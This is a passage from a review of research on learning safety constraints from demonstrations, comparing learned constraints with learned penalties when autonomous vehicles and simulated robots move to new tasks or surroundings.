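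The argument about transfer rests on analysis, without experiments. If a manufacturer gives the lorry's constraint to a car with good brakes, the car will avoid places where it would have been safe, and it may sometimes find no permitted route. Transferring a constraint from a very agile vehicle to a clumsy one does no harm, because the constraint still forbids the obstacle itself and a policy that plans ahead will keep its distance. Transferring one from a moderately agile vehicle to a clumsy one can again make the vehicle too cautious.

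So the predicted error is too much caution rather than danger, provided that the new system accounts for its own braking distance when it plans. A lorry that only checked whether it was currently inside a car's 25-metre zone could get as close as 26 metres, when it would be too late to stop.

This result is weaker evidence against the methods of both Lindner papers than it first appears. The constraint in Qadri and colleagues' experiment is a function of the car's position and heading, while a feature such as "distance to the nearest car" or "has crashed" describes what happened, whatever the vehicle. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints on features that don't depend on the dynamics, and also learning from several vehicles and forbidding only what all the learned constraints forbid. Learning only from safe behaviour also contributes to the ambiguity. A passenger who judges simulated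 rides, including bad ones, can separate the two rules by accepting a late stop and rejecting a collision.

### Learning a penalty and reusing it as a constraint

The usual form of inverse constrained reinforcement learning nests three searches. The outer search is for the constraint, the middle one is for the penalty weight that enforces it, and the inner one is for the policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), argue that the middle search is unnecessary if the learner can multiply its constraint function by any positive number, because the function can then include the weight. For example, learning a function c and then a weight of 3 is the same as learning 3c. Removing the middle search leaves ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the known reward added.

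The comparison between the two approaches used five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of the track. The plain version of the simpler method broke the constraint less often than an established three-level method on most summary measures. A version with several practical improvements also earned clearly more reward before its first violation. When 20, 50 or 80 percent of the demonstrated runs contained violations, the established method had no clear advantage, despite its reputation for coping better with imperfect demonstrations. The simpler method earned significantly more reward in the 20 percent case.

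Results varied a lot between runs, and the two approaches used different algorithms to train their policies, which could explain part of the gap. Hugessen and colleagues don't conclude that the simpler approach is always better.

This argument is about how to learn constraints, not whether to use them. Hugessen and colleagues say that the learned function differs from the three-level method's only in scale, and that a designer can still use it as a constraint in a new task, where the system finds a new weight. If the rule is that the total must be zero, the scale doesn't matter, since c ≤ 0 and 3c ≤ 0 allow the same behaviour. If some violation is acceptable, the designer has to rescale the threshold along with the function.

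*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the designer carries the learned penalty into a new task unchanged. Suppose one route earns a reward of 2 but passes through a forbidden place, while another avoids it and earns 1. The demonstrator takes the second. A learner can explain this choice with a penalty of 1.2 on the forbidden place, which lowers the first route's total to 0.8. If the surroundings then change slightly so that the routes earn 2.2 and 0.8, the same penalty leaves the forbidden route with 1.0, and the learner takes it. A learner that had recorded the place as forbidden would still take the other route.

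Their first theorem shows that the number of training samples guaranteed to be enough is larger for the constraint than for the penalty by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Ignoring other constants, that factor is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The extra samples are used to find out which of the unused actions would have earned more than the demonstrator's. Both sample counts are upper bounds, so the real difference may be much smaller.

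A learned constraint of the "never do this" kind provably keeps blocking an action in new surroundings if the action was both forbidden and tempting in the old surroundings and is still both in the new ones. Under some conditions, a penalty transferred in the same way leads to unsafe behaviour. If the rule allows a limited amount of violation, the learned constraint loses its guarantee, but it still works better than a penalty when rewards change.

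A third theorem bounds how much reward the policy loses by using the learned constraint. It assumes that the true constraint stays the same and that the policy keeps exploring. The loss is guaranteed to be small if the learned constraint would work well with the new reward in the old surroundings, and if either the dynamics have changed little or the constraint is nearly exact.

A driver in light traffic gains nothing by using the hard shoulder, so avoiding it is no evidence that it is forbidden. In a traffic jam, using the shoulder would save a lot of time, and a constraint learned in light traffic might allow it. CoCoRL makes the opposite mistake by excluding anything outside the demonstrated range, even if it is harmless.

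Yue and colleagues ran experiments on four small grids with forbidden cells. Between training and test, the share of random moves rose from 5 to 10 percent, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four grids. Learning with the penalty was faster in the original grids but led to violations in the new ones. The constraint led to no violations in the new grids and earned nearly the same reward as the demonstrator. Multiplying the reward by 15 without changing the penalty is a harsh test, since a designer who noticed the change of scale could have rescaled the penalty.

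The two papers are therefore compatible. A manufacturer could learn a penalty with the method of Hugessen and colleagues, which takes less computation, and then use that penalty as a constraint to avoid the failure that Yue and colleagues found.

### Human demonstrations in familiar surroundings

A constraint that fails in its original surroundings is unlikely to hold in new ones. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) used demonstrations from a human at a keyboard, who completed 40 runs of each of four simulated tasks without any violations. The table gives the average cost of violations in the same tasks for a learner that ignored safety, for VICRL, which infers an explicit constraint, and for the paper's new method, SafeQIL.

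| Task | Ignoring safety | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 49 | 63 | 34 | 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392 | 5 | 29 | 0 |
| Press buttons | 299 | 35 | 70 | 0 |
| Push an object | 245 | 56 | 57 | 0 |

The inferred constraint worked well for the boundary, the simplest of the four rules, but didn't help with obstacles. In the last two tasks, VICRL cut violations sharply, but its policies received negative reward. SafeQIL lowers the estimated value of actions in situations unlike those in the demonstrations, without trying to identify a constraint. It also struggled with the last two tasks. Each method was run with only three random seeds, so some of these averages are very uncertain. Still, none of the methods came close to the human's record of zero violations in all four tasks, even though the tasks hadn't changed.

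### What changed between training and test

The studies disagree less once we separate what each one changed.

| Study | What the constraint limits | What changed at the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues | Feature totals of a drive, with the true weights supplied | Goal, or vehicles on the road | Constraint held; penalty needed a new weight |
| Lindner, Chen and colleagues | Feature totals, learned | Goal, movement rules, or other drivers | Safe, sometimes by standing still |
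| Kim and colleagues | The robot's position, learned | Nothing | Ten tasks together gave roughly the right walls |
| Qadri and colleagues | Position and heading, learned | Nothing; they analysed a change of vehicle | Too much caution predicted |
| Hugessen and colleagues | Mostly position, learned | Nothing | Simpler learning did as well or better |
| Yue and colleagues | Grid cells and moves, learned | Size of the reward, and randomness | Constraint held; penalty failed |

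The evidence is strongest for a change of goal. In three studies that changed the goal, or at least the reward, the constraint held each time while a fixed penalty failed. This agrees with the mathematics, since changing the reward doesn't affect a limit that doesn't depend on it. Whether a constraint holds in new surroundings depends on what it describes. A limit on how close the car gets to other cars still applies when those cars move, but a map of forbidden positions is useless on another road. A different vehicle requires new demonstrations or features that describe outcomes.

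In each of these transfer tests, the researchers changed the reward, the surroundings or both, but kept the rule fixed. A passenger's rules may change with the situation. For example, someone who objects to crossing a lane marking on an open road may want the car to cross one to get past a broken-down lorry.

A manufacturer can easily check whether the old constraint is too loose for the new task by using it to choose a controller and asking 20 new passengers about the ride. If one passenger in five would object, the chance that all 20 accept is about 1 percent. It is harder to notice that the constraint is too strict, because passengers who accept a slow ride give no sign that they would have accepted a faster one. To find out, the manufacturer has to try some controllers that the old constraint rejects.
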